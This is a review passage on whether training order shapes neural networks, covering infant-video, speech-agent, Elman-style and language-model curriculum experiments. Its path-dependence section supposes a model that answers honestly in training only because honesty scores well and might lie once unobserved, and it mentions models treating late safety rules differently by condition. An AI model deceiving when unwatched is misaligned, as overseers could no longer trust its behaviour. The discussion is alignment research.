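In their own experiment, Sheybani and colleagues kept the ages apart. They used 41 hours of video from infants aged 2 to 4 months, 42 hours from infants aged 6 to 8 months, and 40 hours from infants aged 10 to 12 months. The infants wore the cameras at home with no experimenter present. Each network trained in three stages of 5,000 updates, and the researchers compared four histories:

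- developmental order, from the youngest infants' video to the oldest
- reversed order, from the oldest to the youngest
- a random mixture of ages in all three stages
- video from adults' head cameras, then from infants aged 6 to 8 months, then from infants aged 10 to 12 months.

The main learning method, which was self-supervised, cut each 16-frame clip into small blocks, hid 90 percent of them and trained the network to fill them in. After training, the researchers froze the networks and used linear probes to test them on three tasks: recognising 101 kinds of action in YouTube clips, recognising ten actions in first-person clips of people handling everyday objects, and telling how a toy was moving, for example whether it was turning or sliding.

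Developmental order gave the best results on these tasks and reversed order the worst. The researchers also ran a test that needs no probe. For each clip, they found the clip with the most similar representation and checked whether it showed the same action. The table gives the percentage of matches on the ten-action set. An untrained network scored 10.1%.

| Training history | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
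|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental | 14.9 | 21.3 | 21.8 |
| Reversed | 10.1 | 10.7 | 17.7 |
| Random mixture | 11.7 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Adults first | 10.5 | 14.3 | 19.1 |

The networks in the reversed group learned almost nothing useful in their first two stages. After 10,000 updates on the older infants' video, they were barely better than an untrained network. Nearly all their progress came in the last stage, when they trained on the youngest infants' video. Training loss showed the same pattern. In the first stage, it fell about 20 times as much in the developmental group as in the reversed group.

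Reversed order therefore seems to have wasted two stages without teaching the networks anything harmful that later training couldn't correct. Those stages even had some delayed value, since the reversed group scored 17.7 after training on the youngest infants' video, while the developmental group had scored 14.9 after training on that age group alone.

The comparison with the random mixture matters more for anyone choosing a curriculum, since nobody would choose the reversed order. The developmental group was 4.8 points ahead of the random group after two stages, but only 1.1 points ahead by the end. On the 101-action set, its lead shrank from 4.9 points to 1.4. Each condition had three seeds, and each seed used a different portion of the recordings, so a lead of about one point could easily be chance.

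The random networks may also have trained on less varied video. Each training set held 1.45 million frames, or about 13 hours, and the staged networks used a new set at every stage. If the random networks kept the same set throughout, they trained on about a third as much distinct video as the staged networks, which could explain some of their deficit.

### Which video came last

The developmental group finished training on video from infants about a year old and the reversed group on video from infants about three months old, with no common final phase. Two of the three tests involved objects in motion or in someone's hands, which one-year-olds see more often than three-month-olds do, so the developmental group may have benefited from training on the most relevant video last.

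The results after stage 1 count somewhat against this explanation. Networks trained only on the youngest infants' video did better on these tests than networks trained only on the oldest infants', so the youngest infants' video can't be poor preparation in itself. But those networks had just started learning, and a network that already has the basics might gain more from the older infants' video.

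The adults-first group provides a better check, because it spent its last two stages, a total of 10,000 updates, on the same age groups as the developmental group. The developmental group still finished 2.7 points ahead on the ten-action set and 2.5 points ahead on the 101-action set. Recency can't explain that lead, so a good first stage had an effect that lasted through two further stages of training.

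However, the adults-first networks never saw the youngest infants' video, so this comparison tests the content of the first stage, not the order of the stages. The gap also shrank from 7.0 points after stage 2 to 2.7 after stage 3, and the experiment stopped too early to show whether it would have levelled off or disappeared.

### Why the youngest infants' video helped

The youngest infants' video produced the largest gradients. Sheybani and colleagues used plain gradient descent, under which a network learns slowly when its gradients are small. Many other optimizers divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so the steps can be reasonably large even when the gradients are small.

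This difference may explain why developmental and reversed order gave comparable accuracy at recognising toys when the researchers replaced plain gradient descent with AdamW, an optimizer of the second kind. That result weakens the case for developmental order. The researchers still regard the overall pattern as robust, and note that it is unclear which optimizer is closer to how people learn to see. But a curriculum has little value to an engineer if changing the optimizer gives the same benefit.

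The researchers attribute the large gradients to the slow changes and simple scenes in the youngest infants' video. To measure how slowly the video changes, they took small patches from pairs of consecutive frames and counted the basic patterns needed to account for 95 percent of the variation. The count was 12 for the youngest infants' video and 33 for the oldest infants'. Single frames from the two age groups showed no such difference, so it must have come from movement.

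They then repeated the training with these properties matched across ages. To remove differences in speed, they trained on single frames, which contain no movement. To remove differences in simplicity, they chose frames from each age group in which about 6 percent of the pixels lay on an edge. Matching speed, simplicity or both greatly narrowed the gap between developmental and reversed order.

The result suggests that age mattered mainly because it correlated with speed and simplicity. If so, slow footage of uncluttered rooms might work as well as video from babies. The human sequence would then be one example of an easy-to-hard curriculum, with no special advantage over others. Its supporters can reply that it is more practical, since most curricula require someone to define and measure difficulty, whereas a child's development already puts easy material first.

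The matching is imperfect because it also changed what the networks had to learn. Networks trained on single frames were worse at recognising actions, since many actions can only be told apart by their movement. Some of the narrowing could therefore come from the networks having less to learn in either order.

Slow input could also help a network learn that different views show the same thing. Two other learning methods in the experiment used pairs of frames recorded 10 to 30 seconds apart. One makes the representations of the two frames more alike and those of unrelated frames less alike, while the other predicts the representation of part of one frame from part of the other. If a baby looks at the same cup for half a minute, both frames show the cup, perhaps in different light, and the network learns to treat the two views as one thing. When the baby is crawling, the frames might show a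 cup and a doorway, so the network learns to represent unrelated things alike. Developmental order beat reversed order with both methods, but by less than it did with the main method.

Order also mattered less when training lasted longer. With enough updates on the youngest infants' video in the last stage, networks in the reversed group approached the performance of those in the developmental group. People who think the effects of order fade would predict this. The result also makes one of Sheybani and colleagues' conclusions look too strong. They suggest that the earliest experience by itself limits what a network can learn from later experience, and they compare this to critical periods. But more training seems to remove most of the limit here, unlike the imbalance in the two-pathway network, which no amount of training could change.

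ModelVsBaby, a follow-up described on the group's research page at Indiana University, compares toddlers with models on common objects shown as realistic pictures, silhouettes, blurred images, arrangements of simple solid shapes, or isolated features. It can show whether the same pictures are difficult for both toddlers and models. To provide evidence about curricula, it would have to include networks trained on the same video in different orders.

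### Blurred and colourless vision

Young infants also get a simplified view of the world, because they see less detail, contrast and colour than adults. Lu and colleagues imitated this with their developmental visual diet, in which images gradually become clearer. Training on this diet made a network rely on shape far more than one trained on sharp images throughout.

Their shuffled control relied on shape less than the network trained in chronological order, which is better evidence about order than anything in the head-camera experiment. Recency probably doesn't explain the difference, because the shuffled network was still getting blurred and washed-out images at the end of its training. Such images hide texture, so if recent training were decisive, the shuffled network should have relied on shape more. The result fits the idea that a network which learns to use outlines first will keep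 using them when texture becomes visible.

But only one network was trained per condition, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the random seed. Staging contrast alone also had about the same effect as staging all three properties, so an engineer who wanted a network that relied on shape might not need the full human sequence, just that one part of the infant's visual development.

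The main benefit of this curriculum was that it made a network more humanlike. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was almost the same with and without it, although a network that relies on shape may cope better when textures are misleading.

In the blur experiment by Achille and colleagues, early blur permanently lowered accuracy under the usual training schedule. This may seem to conflict with the visual diet results because the blur was removed differently. They kept the blur constant and then removed it all at once, when the learning rate had already fallen, whereas the images in the visual diet cleared gradually. A network may be able to adjust to small improvements as they come. A direct test would give two groups of networks the same total blur and the same learning rates, and remove the blur suddenly for one group and gradually for the other.

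### A thousand days of speech

Researchers have recently tried the same idea with language, using much longer records of children's lives. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day. The median home took part for 944 days, and the project collected about 1.18 million hours of audio and video. Families could delete any recordings. The researchers found that each household had its own stable vocabulary, which occasional recordings failed to capture.

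*The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) used these recordings to train a separate learning agent for each of eight infants. Each agent only receives the speech that microphones picked up near one child, and takes no actions. The study appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reported in November that *Science* had published it.

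Each agent has two main parts, an encoder and a decoder, which both start with random weights. The encoder receives speech in 20-millisecond slices and sorts each slice into one of 512 sound units, which it has to learn on its own. The decoder learns to predict the next unit from the ones before it. A word is correctly predicted when the decoder confidently predicts the units that make up at least 90 percent of its duration, and the researchers count it as learned after 15 correct predictions. Each week, they test the agent on speech from the following week, which it hasn't yet trained on.

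The agent hears the recordings in chronological order, one day at a time, starting at a simulated age of two months. Speech increases from 2 hours a day in the early months to 8 at 14 months. The decoder's learning rate starts low and rises later, so that the agent learns most of its words after its sound units have stabilized.

This curriculum only partly resembles the one in the head-camera experiment. Older agents hear more speech per day, but the design doesn't make that speech more complex. The researchers also transcribed all the speech and had a text-to-speech program read it out in eight adult female voices, one modelled on the child's mother. This kept only the words and their order, removing background noise and the natural rhythm and melody of the speech. If parents spoke more slowly or clearly to a younger baby, the agent didn't hear the difference.

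The agents nevertheless learned to distinguish nearly all of the 39 English speech sounds that the researchers tested. Each of the eight agents learned between 36 and 38. One agent, trained on the recordings of a child the researchers call Coral, learned all but the "zh" sound in "measure", which was too rare in the recordings. The agents learned most of these sounds by 12 to 15 months and went on to learn thousands of words.

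### The match with each child

Raviv and colleagues used 649 words from a standard checklist to compare the agents' vocabularies with monthly reports in which caregivers marked the words their child understood. For each child, they noted when the child and the agent reached 10 percent of the list, 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent. The two dates were 22 days apart on average, and the averages for individual children ranged from 15 to 56 days.

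This close match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had fitted three settings to each child:

- They chose the batch size, the amount of speech the agent processes before it changes its weights, so that the encoder would have had about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words. That is roughly how many updates the encoder needs to settle.
- They timed the rise in the decoder's learning rate to fit the age at which the child knew about half the words on the list.
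- They tried 25, 30, 35 and 40 daily exposures to speech and kept the number that gave the best match.

The curve fitted to the child's vocabulary has only two free numbers, the age at which the child knew half the words and how steeply the vocabulary grew around that age. Three settings were adjusted to the child, so a good match in timing is unsurprising. The agents matched the steepness only partly, since they tended to start learning words a little later than the children and then learned faster.

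Some points on the curves are also extrapolations. Caregivers stopped reporting comprehension at 16 months, so the researchers extended each child's curve from there. For three children, they also extended the agent's curve because the recordings ran out. A harder test would be to fit the settings on a child's first words and predict the rest, or to apply the settings fitted to one child to another child's recordings.

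### Less speech and less replay

Coral's agent learned fewer words when it got less speech. With 10 percent of each day's speech, it had learned none of the 649 checklist words by 24 months, and with 30 percent it had learned 80. With 70 percent, it learned about 90 percent as many as with all the speech. The loss was greater for rarer words. When the count included every word in the home, the agent with half the speech learned only about 19 percent of the full vocabulary. Raviv and colleagues conclude that a learner needs dense experience, partly because many words come up only occasionally.

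Their training method suggests another possible cause. The number of updates an agent has made by a given age is:

updates = hours of speech so far × daily exposures × updates per hour

For example, an agent that hears 1,000 hours of speech with 25 daily exposures, at 4 updates per hour, makes 100,000 updates. With a tenth of the speech, it makes only 10,000. An agent that hears less speech therefore also gets less training, unless the researchers change its other settings to compensate.

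The decoder could be especially affected, because its learning rate rises after a set number of updates rather than at a set age. The curve fitted to Coral's vocabulary reaches half the checklist at around 16 months. If daily speech rose linearly from 2 hours to 8, the agent with all the speech had heard roughly 2,300 hours by then. By 24 months, an agent with 30 percent of the speech would have heard only about 1,300 hours, so its decoder might still have been learning at a reduced rate when the researchers counted its words. An agent with 70 percent would have heard about 2,900 hours, more than the agent with all the speech had heard at 16 months. This might explain why the vocabulary was so small at 30 percent and nearly complete at 70.

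Replay had an equally large effect. At the end of each simulated day, the agent trains again on speech from earlier days, drawing more often on recent ones. The researchers liken this to how sleep is thought to strengthen memories. Coral's agent struggled to learn words with only 1 to 5 daily exposures in total. About 25 to 30 were enough, and more added little.

The formula raises the same difficulty here. If the other settings stay the same, an agent trained once on the speech makes 1/25 as many updates as one trained on it 25 times. The experiment therefore shows that a single pass through the speech is too little training for this kind of network, but not that the agent needs to revisit earlier days. To test that, the researchers could train an agent 25 times on each day's speech without returning to earlier days. If it learned as many words as the original agent, repeating each day's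 speech would be enough. If it forgot rare words between occurrences, replaying older speech would help it retain them in a way that same-day repetition can't.

So much replay also blurs the order of the days. With 25 exposures, each 8 hours of new speech comes with 192 hours of replay, so 96 percent of the training is replay. Some of the order remains because the replay favours recent days, but the agent's history is much closer to a slowly growing mixture than to a strict sequence.

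### The missing shuffled agent

Raviv and colleagues contrast their chronological training with the usual practice of shuffling the data, but their text and methods don't describe an agent that heard the same speech in shuffled order. Their results show that an agent can learn sounds and words from a child's days in sequence, given enough replay, but not that the sequence helped. An agent trained on shuffled days might have learned as many words or more.

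They also built in the delay in word learning by limiting the decoder's learning rate early on. Training an agent whose decoder learns at full speed from the start would test whether the delay is useful. The delay might help, because a decoder that starts early has to predict units whose meaning is still changing. But it might make no difference by 24 months, because the decoder has a long time to relearn.

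A fair test of the sequence would keep the daily hours, the decoder's schedule and the number of exposures the same, but fill each simulated day with speech drawn at random from the whole recording period. It should compare the agents' final vocabularies rather than how closely they follow the child's curve, because shuffling changes when an agent first hears each word. A shuffled agent could learn the words in a different order from the child and still know just as many at the end.

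## Language models: does it matter when material is met

The idea that a child's limitations help it learn language is much older than the 1kD recordings. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small network on an artificial language that resembled English. The network failed when it got the whole language from the start. It succeeded when its first sentences were simple, and also when it got the whole language but began with a short memory that gradually lengthened. Elman called this starting small. If he was right, early training can determine whether a network learns a grammar at all, a much larger effect of order than a few points on a test.

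### Starting small

Elman's network read sentences one word at a time and predicted the next word. After each word, it copied the activity of its 70 internal units and fed the copy back in with the next word. This copy was its only memory of the sentence so far.

The grammar had singular and plural nouns, verbs that did or did not take an object, and relative clauses. In the sentence "girl who chases dogs sees boys", for example, the network had to predict "sees" rather than "see", because the subject is "girl", not the closer noun "dogs". When Elman trained the network on the full language, it made mistakes even on its training sentences. It sometimes matched a verb to a distant subject but got a neighbouring subject and verb wrong. He tried other starting weights, network designs and learning settings, but it still failed.

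He then split the training into five phases, each with 10,000 new sentences that the network went through five times. The share of sentences with relative clauses rose from 0 to 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. The network did well in every phase, including on sentences it had not trained on.

Elman pointed out that children do not get such a curriculum, since they hear adult grammar from the beginning, but their memory does grow. In a second experiment, he gave the network the full language throughout but wiped its memory after every third or fourth word. He wiped it less often in later phases, after every four or five words, then five or six, then six or seven, and finally not at all. The first phase needed 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the final results were just as good.

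He gave the same explanation for both experiments. A network that remembers only three words can't learn a relation that spans ten, so long sentences are mostly noise to it. It first learns from short stretches, which teach it to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and keeps no record of past examples, so the network has to build later learning on those distinctions. This early learning keeps the network near a good solution in a large space of mostly poor ones.

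The same mechanism can do harm, as Elman showed with the exclusive-or task, where the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. If training leaves out the case where both inputs are 1 until late, the network usually learns the rule "at least one input is 1", which fits the other three cases. It then can't change its weights enough to fit the fourth. Here a network needs all the data from the start, so starting small helps only if the simple material leads towards the right rule.

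Elman's first experiment changed the content of the training as well as its order. Across the five phases, half of the 50,000 sentences had relative clauses. Later researchers who repeated the work reported that three quarters of the sentences had them in the training set on which his network had failed. The staged network therefore had easier sentences overall, and training a network on the same 50,000 sentences in shuffled order would have shown whether that was enough for it to succeed. The memory experiment avoids this problem because the network received the full language in every phase.

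### The attempt to repeat it

In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (Rohde and Plaut, 1997), the same kind of network learned well from the full language without starting small. Two groups of networks each made 26 training passes. One group trained throughout on a set of sentences of which 75 percent were complex, with a lower learning rate on the last pass. The other group spent five passes each on sets with 0, 25 and 50 percent complex sentences, then finished with the same 11 passes as the first group.

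Rohde and Plaut ran the comparison on six versions of the language. One had only grammatical rules, much like Elman's. The others also limited who could do what. For example, only people could walk something, and it had to be a dog. In the most English-like version, these limits also applied between a noun and the clause that described it. For each group and version, they trained 20 networks and averaged the results of the best 16.

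Starting small did not do better in any of the six versions, and overall it did significantly worse. The networks that started with the full language had an average error of between 0.024 and 0.092 in the three versions for which Rohde and Plaut give figures, compared with 2.6 before training. The comparison somewhat favours these networks, because they had spent 26 passes on the kind of sentences in the test, while those that started small had spent 11. But Rohde and Plaut had lengthened the last phase so that the networks that started small could stop improving before the test.

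The two set-ups differed in several ways besides the sentences:

| Setting | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | between −0.001 and 0.001 | between −1 and 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1, later 0.06 | 0.004, later 0.0003 |
| Momentum (carrying over part of each step into the next) | none | 0.9 |
| Predicted probabilities | need not add up to 1 | always add up to 1 |
| Error measure | squared difference | divergence between probabilities |

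When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings close to Elman's, their networks did far worse. The squared error was 0.088 when the networks started with the full language and 0.107 when they started small, compared with 0.0042 under Rohde and Plaut's own settings. Elman's settings may explain why his network failed on the full language, but they don't explain why it succeeded when it started small, since starting small still gave the larger error here.

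The tiny starting weights are a plausible cause. In the two-pathway network from the section on lasting marks, each weight grew in proportion to the weight in the next layer, so a network whose weights start near zero barely changes at first. A recurrent network has a similar problem, because information about an early word has to pass through the same small weights several times before it reaches the verb.

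Rohde and Plaut looked for conditions in which starting small would help, and found one. They removed every connection between a main clause and the clause inside it, and made every sentence complex. Starting small then cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. In such a language, the words between a subject and its verb don't help the network remember the subject. In English, a clause about dogs mostly describes things that dogs do, so it gives hints about the noun. Rohde and Plaut argue that networks use these hints to learn short-range relations first and longer ones later, without anyone arranging the data. If so, the early stage would arise on its own, and Elman would not need to impose one.

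Elman was partly motivated by E. M. Gold's 1967 proof that a learner who gets only correct sentences, and no corrections, can't work out a language as complex as English. Starting small offered a way round this without relying on inborn knowledge of grammar. Rohde and Plaut reply in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999) that the proof does not apply if sentences occur with stable probabilities. A learner that predicts the next word is then corrected whenever an expected word does not appear.

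The 1997 comparison is better evidence about staged sentences than Elman's, because it used 240 networks and gave both groups the same number of passes. In the 1999 article, Rohde and Plaut also tested networks that began with a limited memory, and concluded that the limit was not necessary either.

### Five years of childhood in order

*CurLL* (Kalyan, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test of a childlike order, based on what children learn up to the age of ten. The researchers divided this material into five stages, one for children up to five and one for each of the following years. They took more than 1,300 learning goals, such as counting objects up to 20, from an American preschool framework and a British primary curriculum. A language model then wrote 23.4 billion tokens of stories, questions and answers covering each goal, using words that children typically know at each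 stage.

They trained a language model with 135 million parameters (weights) on this text in several ways. The table gives the final scores on each stage's test, where higher is better.

| Training | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages in order | 11.56 | 11.18 | 10.79 | 10.64 | 10.44 |
| All stages mixed | 12.73 | 11.56 | 10.88 | 10.60 | 9.79 |
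| Stage 4 only | 10.43 | 10.32 | 10.02 | 9.86 | 9.82 |

The model trained in order averaged 10.92, and the model trained on the mixture averaged 11.11. Training in order helped on the last stage and hurt most on the first, as expected if recent training has more influence. The model trained in order scored 12.62 on the stage 0 test right after that stage, but by the end of training it had lost more than a point through forgetting.

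One result might favour the human sequence. On the stage 4 test, the model trained on the earlier stages first scored 10.44, while the model trained only on stage 4 scored 9.82. The earlier stages evidently prepared the model for the last one, but they might have done so in any order. To find out, the researchers could shuffle stages 0 to 3 together and leave stage 4 at the end. That model would have the same content and recent experience as the one trained in order.

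The stages may also have been too similar to test the idea properly. Standard readability formulas, which estimate the school grade a text suits, put the average passage at grade 4.6 in stage 0 and 6.4 in stage 4. By that measure, the five stages covered less than two grades, and the stage 0 text, meant for children under five, was suitable for ten-year-olds.

Human-written text has not given a clearer result. In the 2023 grammar experiment described in the experiments section, models that went from simple to complex texts did not significantly beat models trained on random samples. In a larger study, *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues trained more than 200 models on up to 100 billion tokens, using six measures of difficulty to sort text from easy to hard. Luo and colleagues list it among several studies in which sorting the whole training set gave limited benefits. They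 also noticed that these studies had generally used a falling learning rate, which turned out to matter a good deal.

### The best text last

Developers of large language models deliberately order their training text, though the order doesn't follow a child's development. They commonly train first on a huge amount of web text, then, in a phase called mid-training, on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text with more mathematics and code. They put the most valuable text last because they expect a model to forget some of what it learned early.

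The one-weight model from the first section shows when this works, because every later example dilutes the influence of the earlier ones. For a run of four examples, the share of the final weight that comes from the second one is:

share of example 2 = r₂ × (1 − r₃) × (1 − r₄)

Here r is the fraction of the distance covered at each step, which depends on the learning rate. The table compares a constant rate with a falling one.

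| Example | Constant rate: r | Share of final weight | Falling rate: r | Share of final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6% | 0.5 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 13% | 0.4 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.2 | 19% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.05 | 5% |

(The rest comes from the starting weight.) The last position has the most influence when the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls during training, an earlier position has the most influence and the last has the least of the four.

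Real language models behave much like this. *Straight to Zero* (2025) measured the loss of finished models on the batches they had trained on, in the original order. Models trained with a constant learning rate, or one that fell only to a tenth of its peak, fitted the last batches too closely. Models whose learning rate fell steadily to zero had their lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* later tested whether high-quality text is best placed at that low point, by training several models that differed only in which tenth of the run contained it. The best model received the high-quality text where this loss was lowest.

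Developers can also change the learning rate to suit the order. With text sorted from worst to best, Luo and colleagues got good results by lowering the rate only to about a third of its peak, instead of the usual three-hundredth. Lowering the rate moderately and averaging the last few checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) raised the average benchmark score by 1.64 percent over shuffled training with a normal falling rate. They also tested a compromise from earlier work that divides the text into three parts and sorts each part separately. With a falling rate, this did better than a single sort but worse than shuffling, and with a constant rate it did no better than a single sort.

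*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* gives more exact guidance on timing, based on more than 250 runs. As the section on experiments described, which order of web text and mathematics worked better depended on the learning rate. The researchers then varied when the rate began to fall. In all 19 of these comparisons, the best results came from introducing the mathematics while the rate was still high and lowering the rate only in the last 10 to 40 percent of the remaining training time. This beat both a constant rate and a rate that began falling as soon as the mathematics was introduced. The best timing was the same when computer code replaced the mathematics.

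A simplified mathematical model in the same work explains the reversal. If the learning rate is constant, all the mathematics should come at the end. If the rate declines strongly enough, and some further assumptions hold, the best order is web text, then a mixture, then mathematics alone. The model takes larger steps on the early mathematics, and less training follows the late mathematics to dilute it.

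Developers have started to use these methods in ordinary model training. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small model trained cheaply on consumer graphics cards, sorted the text within each source by quality, continued training from a late checkpoint at a constant learning rate, and averaged six checkpoints.

So order affects language models up to at least 3.9 billion parameters, the size of the largest model in this group of experiments. But the benefit comes from what the model trained on last, or shortly before the learning rate fell, and has little to do with the first view, that early experience shapes everything learned later. In the constant-rate case, the first of four examples contributes 6 percent of the final weight, and in a run of thousands its share would be negligible. None of these experiments gave all the models a long common phase afterwards, so those who think the effects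 of order fade can expect the advantage of the best text to fade too.

At a constant learning rate, however, the model became worse at predicting web text the more the mathematics was concentrated at the end of training. A developer who looked only at the mathematics score would miss this loss and overestimate the improvement.

### High and low path dependence

Changing the order of training might alter a model's dispositions without changing its abilities. Its dispositions are how it tends to act when several ways of acting would have earned the same score in training. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because arguments in that field often depend on whether path dependence is high or low. Path dependence is high if training runs with the same data and objective can produce models with different dispositions, even when all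 the models do equally well in training, and low if the dispositions end up much the same whatever happens along the way.

Suppose two models answer honestly all through training. One has honesty among its aims, while the other has a different aim and answers honestly because it has worked out that honest answers get high scores. We can't tell them apart by their training loss, but the second model might lie once it could tell that nobody was checking.

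If training is highly path dependent, what a model learns first could affect how it turns out. A model that learned to value honesty before it knew how developers train and test models might keep that value after learning about training and testing. A model that learned about training first might never need to value honesty, because it could already give the right answers by working out what scores well. Developers could then teach values early and information about training later. But a small accident early in a run might also change how the model turns out, so a good result from one run would be weaker evidence about the next.

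If path dependence were low, carefully ordering the training material would be wasted effort. The result would depend on which kind of model the data and the objective favour overall, for instance because one kind is simpler to encode in the weights. If that were the wrong kind, developers would have to change the data or the objective. But they could study one model and expect the next one to be similar.

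The experiments on test scores don't settle whether order affects a model's dispositions, because a disposition may be easier to shift than an ability. In Chen's experiment, for example, the arrangement of the training data strongly affected which of two conventions a model used but hardly changed its total accuracy. The training loss constrains the choice between two habits less when both are compatible with good performance. However, this result may not extend to an aim like honesty, which is very different from a convention for writing answers.

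Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model's internal activity can be used to tell roughly when it last trained on a fact, and that some of this signal remains after mixed training. If the same is true of rules of conduct, a model would carry information that separates rules learned in a late safety phase from those learned earlier. It could then, in principle, follow the two kinds under different conditions. The experiment does not show whether a model would ever act on such information.

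### Safety data early or late

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether the timing of safety training matters. Developers usually teach a language model to refuse harmful requests after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. Later fine-tuning can easily undo this training, even when the new data are harmless. The researchers asked whether safety lessons would be harder to undo if they were given during pretraining, and when they should start.

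They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each, and used three kinds of lesson:

- Harmful web pages, which another language model had rewritten to explain why the material was dangerous.
- Conversations in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a refusal with reasons.
- A special marker, scattered through harmful text, that the model learned to predict like any other word.

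The lessons began at the start of pretraining in one model, after 20 percent of it in a second, and after 60 percent in a third. The second and third models trained only on text that was already safe until their lessons began. A fourth model trained on safe text throughout and never got the lessons. The researchers also repeated the experiment without the marker.

The researchers tested each model at three points: straight after pretraining, after a standard course of instruction training that included safety examples, and after one further pass through a set of school mathematics problems. The last test matters most here because it shows whether an effect of timing survives training unrelated to safety.

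With ordinary text generation, the models whose lessons began after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining gave the fewest harmful answers at the first two points. The model that never had the lessons was the least safe after pretraining, even though it had seen no harmful text. After the mathematics training, the model whose lessons began at 20 percent was the safest, so the effect of timing survived, and the researchers found it clearest at this point. However, the mathematics training was one pass through a small set of problems, which is little compared with the 600 billion tokens before it, and longer training might have narrowed the gap.

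The result changed with a generation method that uses the marker. This method keeps ten candidate continuations at a time and drops the half in which the marker is most likely to come next. With this method, the model that had received the lessons from the start was the safest at all three points. Sam and colleagues hypothesize that it had more time to learn which text the marker goes with. To explain the result for ordinary generation, they hypothesize that a model may learn safety lessons more deeply once it has a basic grasp of language and the world, which resembles the argument for easy-to-hard curricula.

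The tests also included attacks, in which a program searched for strings of characters that would make the model comply with a harmful request. With ordinary generation, timing made no noticeable difference to the attacks' success. With the marker method, the models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted the attacks much better than the one that started at zero. So even within the marker method, the best starting point depended on whether anyone was attacking the model.

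### Timing or quantity

An earlier start also meant more lessons. The models that started the lessons at zero, 20 and 60 percent of training had them in the mix for the last 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that timing must matter beyond quantity because more lessons did not consistently make a model safer. That doesn't follow, because a moderate quantity could be better than a small or a large one. If the ideal were around 400 billion tokens, a start at 20 or 60 percent would beat a start at zero even if timing had no effect.

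The experiment also can't show that early safety lessons have an effect that lasts after they stop, as the first view claims, because all three models were still receiving lessons when pretraining ended. A better design would give every model the same 100 billion tokens of lessons, either at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or spread evenly throughout, and then put all the models through the same long final phase.

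Each starting point also seems to have been tested with only one pretrained model. The published error bars for ordinary generation come from five random seeds, but the results with the marker method have none because that method always gives the same answer. The seeds must therefore have varied the generated answers, not the pretraining. Without a second model for each starting point, nobody can tell how much of the difference between 20 and 60 percent is due to chance in pretraining.

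Starting the lessons early did not make the models less capable. Their average score on seven standard benchmarks was 37.2 percent when lessons began at the start of training, 36.7 percent when they began 20 percent of the way through, 35.6 percent when they began 60 percent of the way through, and 36.1 percent with no lessons. With ordinary generation, the models that had lessons early were also slightly more likely to answer harmless requests.

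The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' internal representations to tell safe text from harmful text. The earlier the lessons had begun, the better the probes separated the two. The effect was slight without the marker and much stronger with it. This fits the view that early experience shapes representations, although the models that started earlier had, again, also received more lessons. But the model with the clearest internal distinction between safe and harmful text was not the one that behaved most safely in ordinary use. Its representation helped mainly when the text-generation method used the marker.

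## Agents that gather their own experience

In the language experiments, researchers decided what each model read and when. An agent that acts partly controls its own experience, because what it has learned affects where it goes, and where it goes determines what it sees next. A small early difference between two agents can therefore grow. If early experience has lasting effects, this feedback could make order matter more for agents than for networks trained on fixed data. The effect of order could still fade if an agent explores enough to eventually see everything.

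### Two rooms

Suppose two simulated robots start with identical networks. Each can visit a room full of cups or a room full of balls. Each room starts with one token, and a robot chooses a room with probability proportional to the room's number of tokens. Every reward adds a token to the room where the robot earned it. The robots differ only in that robot 1 earns its first reward in the cup room and robot 2 in the ball room. After that, every visit brings a reward.

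Robot 1 now has two tokens for the cup room and one for the ball room, so its chance of returning to the cups is 2/3. Averaged over many robots that start this way, that chance stays at 2/3. Over the next 900 visits, robot 1 will see the cups 600 times on average and robot 2 will see them 300 times, so a difference of one visit leads to an average difference of 300. But about a quarter of robots that start like robot 1 end up spending most of their time with the balls.

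How much the first reward matters depends on how strongly rewards affect the choice of room:

| Chance of choosing a room is proportional to | Robot 1's chance of returning to the cups after its first reward | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of its tokens | 59% | both robots divide their time evenly |
| its tokens | 67% | the average share of visits to the cups stays at 67% for robot 1 and 33% for robot 2 |
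| its tokens squared | 80% | each robot ends up visiting only one room |

If each room's chance of being chosen is proportional to the square of its token count, robot 1 has a 54 percent chance of never seeing the balls again. If it is proportional to the square root, the first reward eventually stops mattering. Random exploration also limits the feedback. A robot that ignores its tokens on one visit in ten and picks a room at random will make at least about 5 percent of its visits to each room.

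### What a yoked control would reveal

Suppose that after 900 visits a linear probe can tell cups apart more accurately from robot 1's internal activity than from robot 2's. The first reward caused this difference, but could have done so in several ways. To find out how, a researcher could give robot 1's recorded experience to a yoked learner, which receives it without acting, and the same recording in shuffled order to another learner.

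In this example, both learners would probably learn to represent cups about as well as robot 1 does. That would mean the robots differ because one saw twice as many cups, not because of the order in which it saw them. The early difference would have led to a difference in content, and even people who think the effects of order fade agree that content matters. If the shuffled learner instead did worse than the yoked one, order itself would matter.

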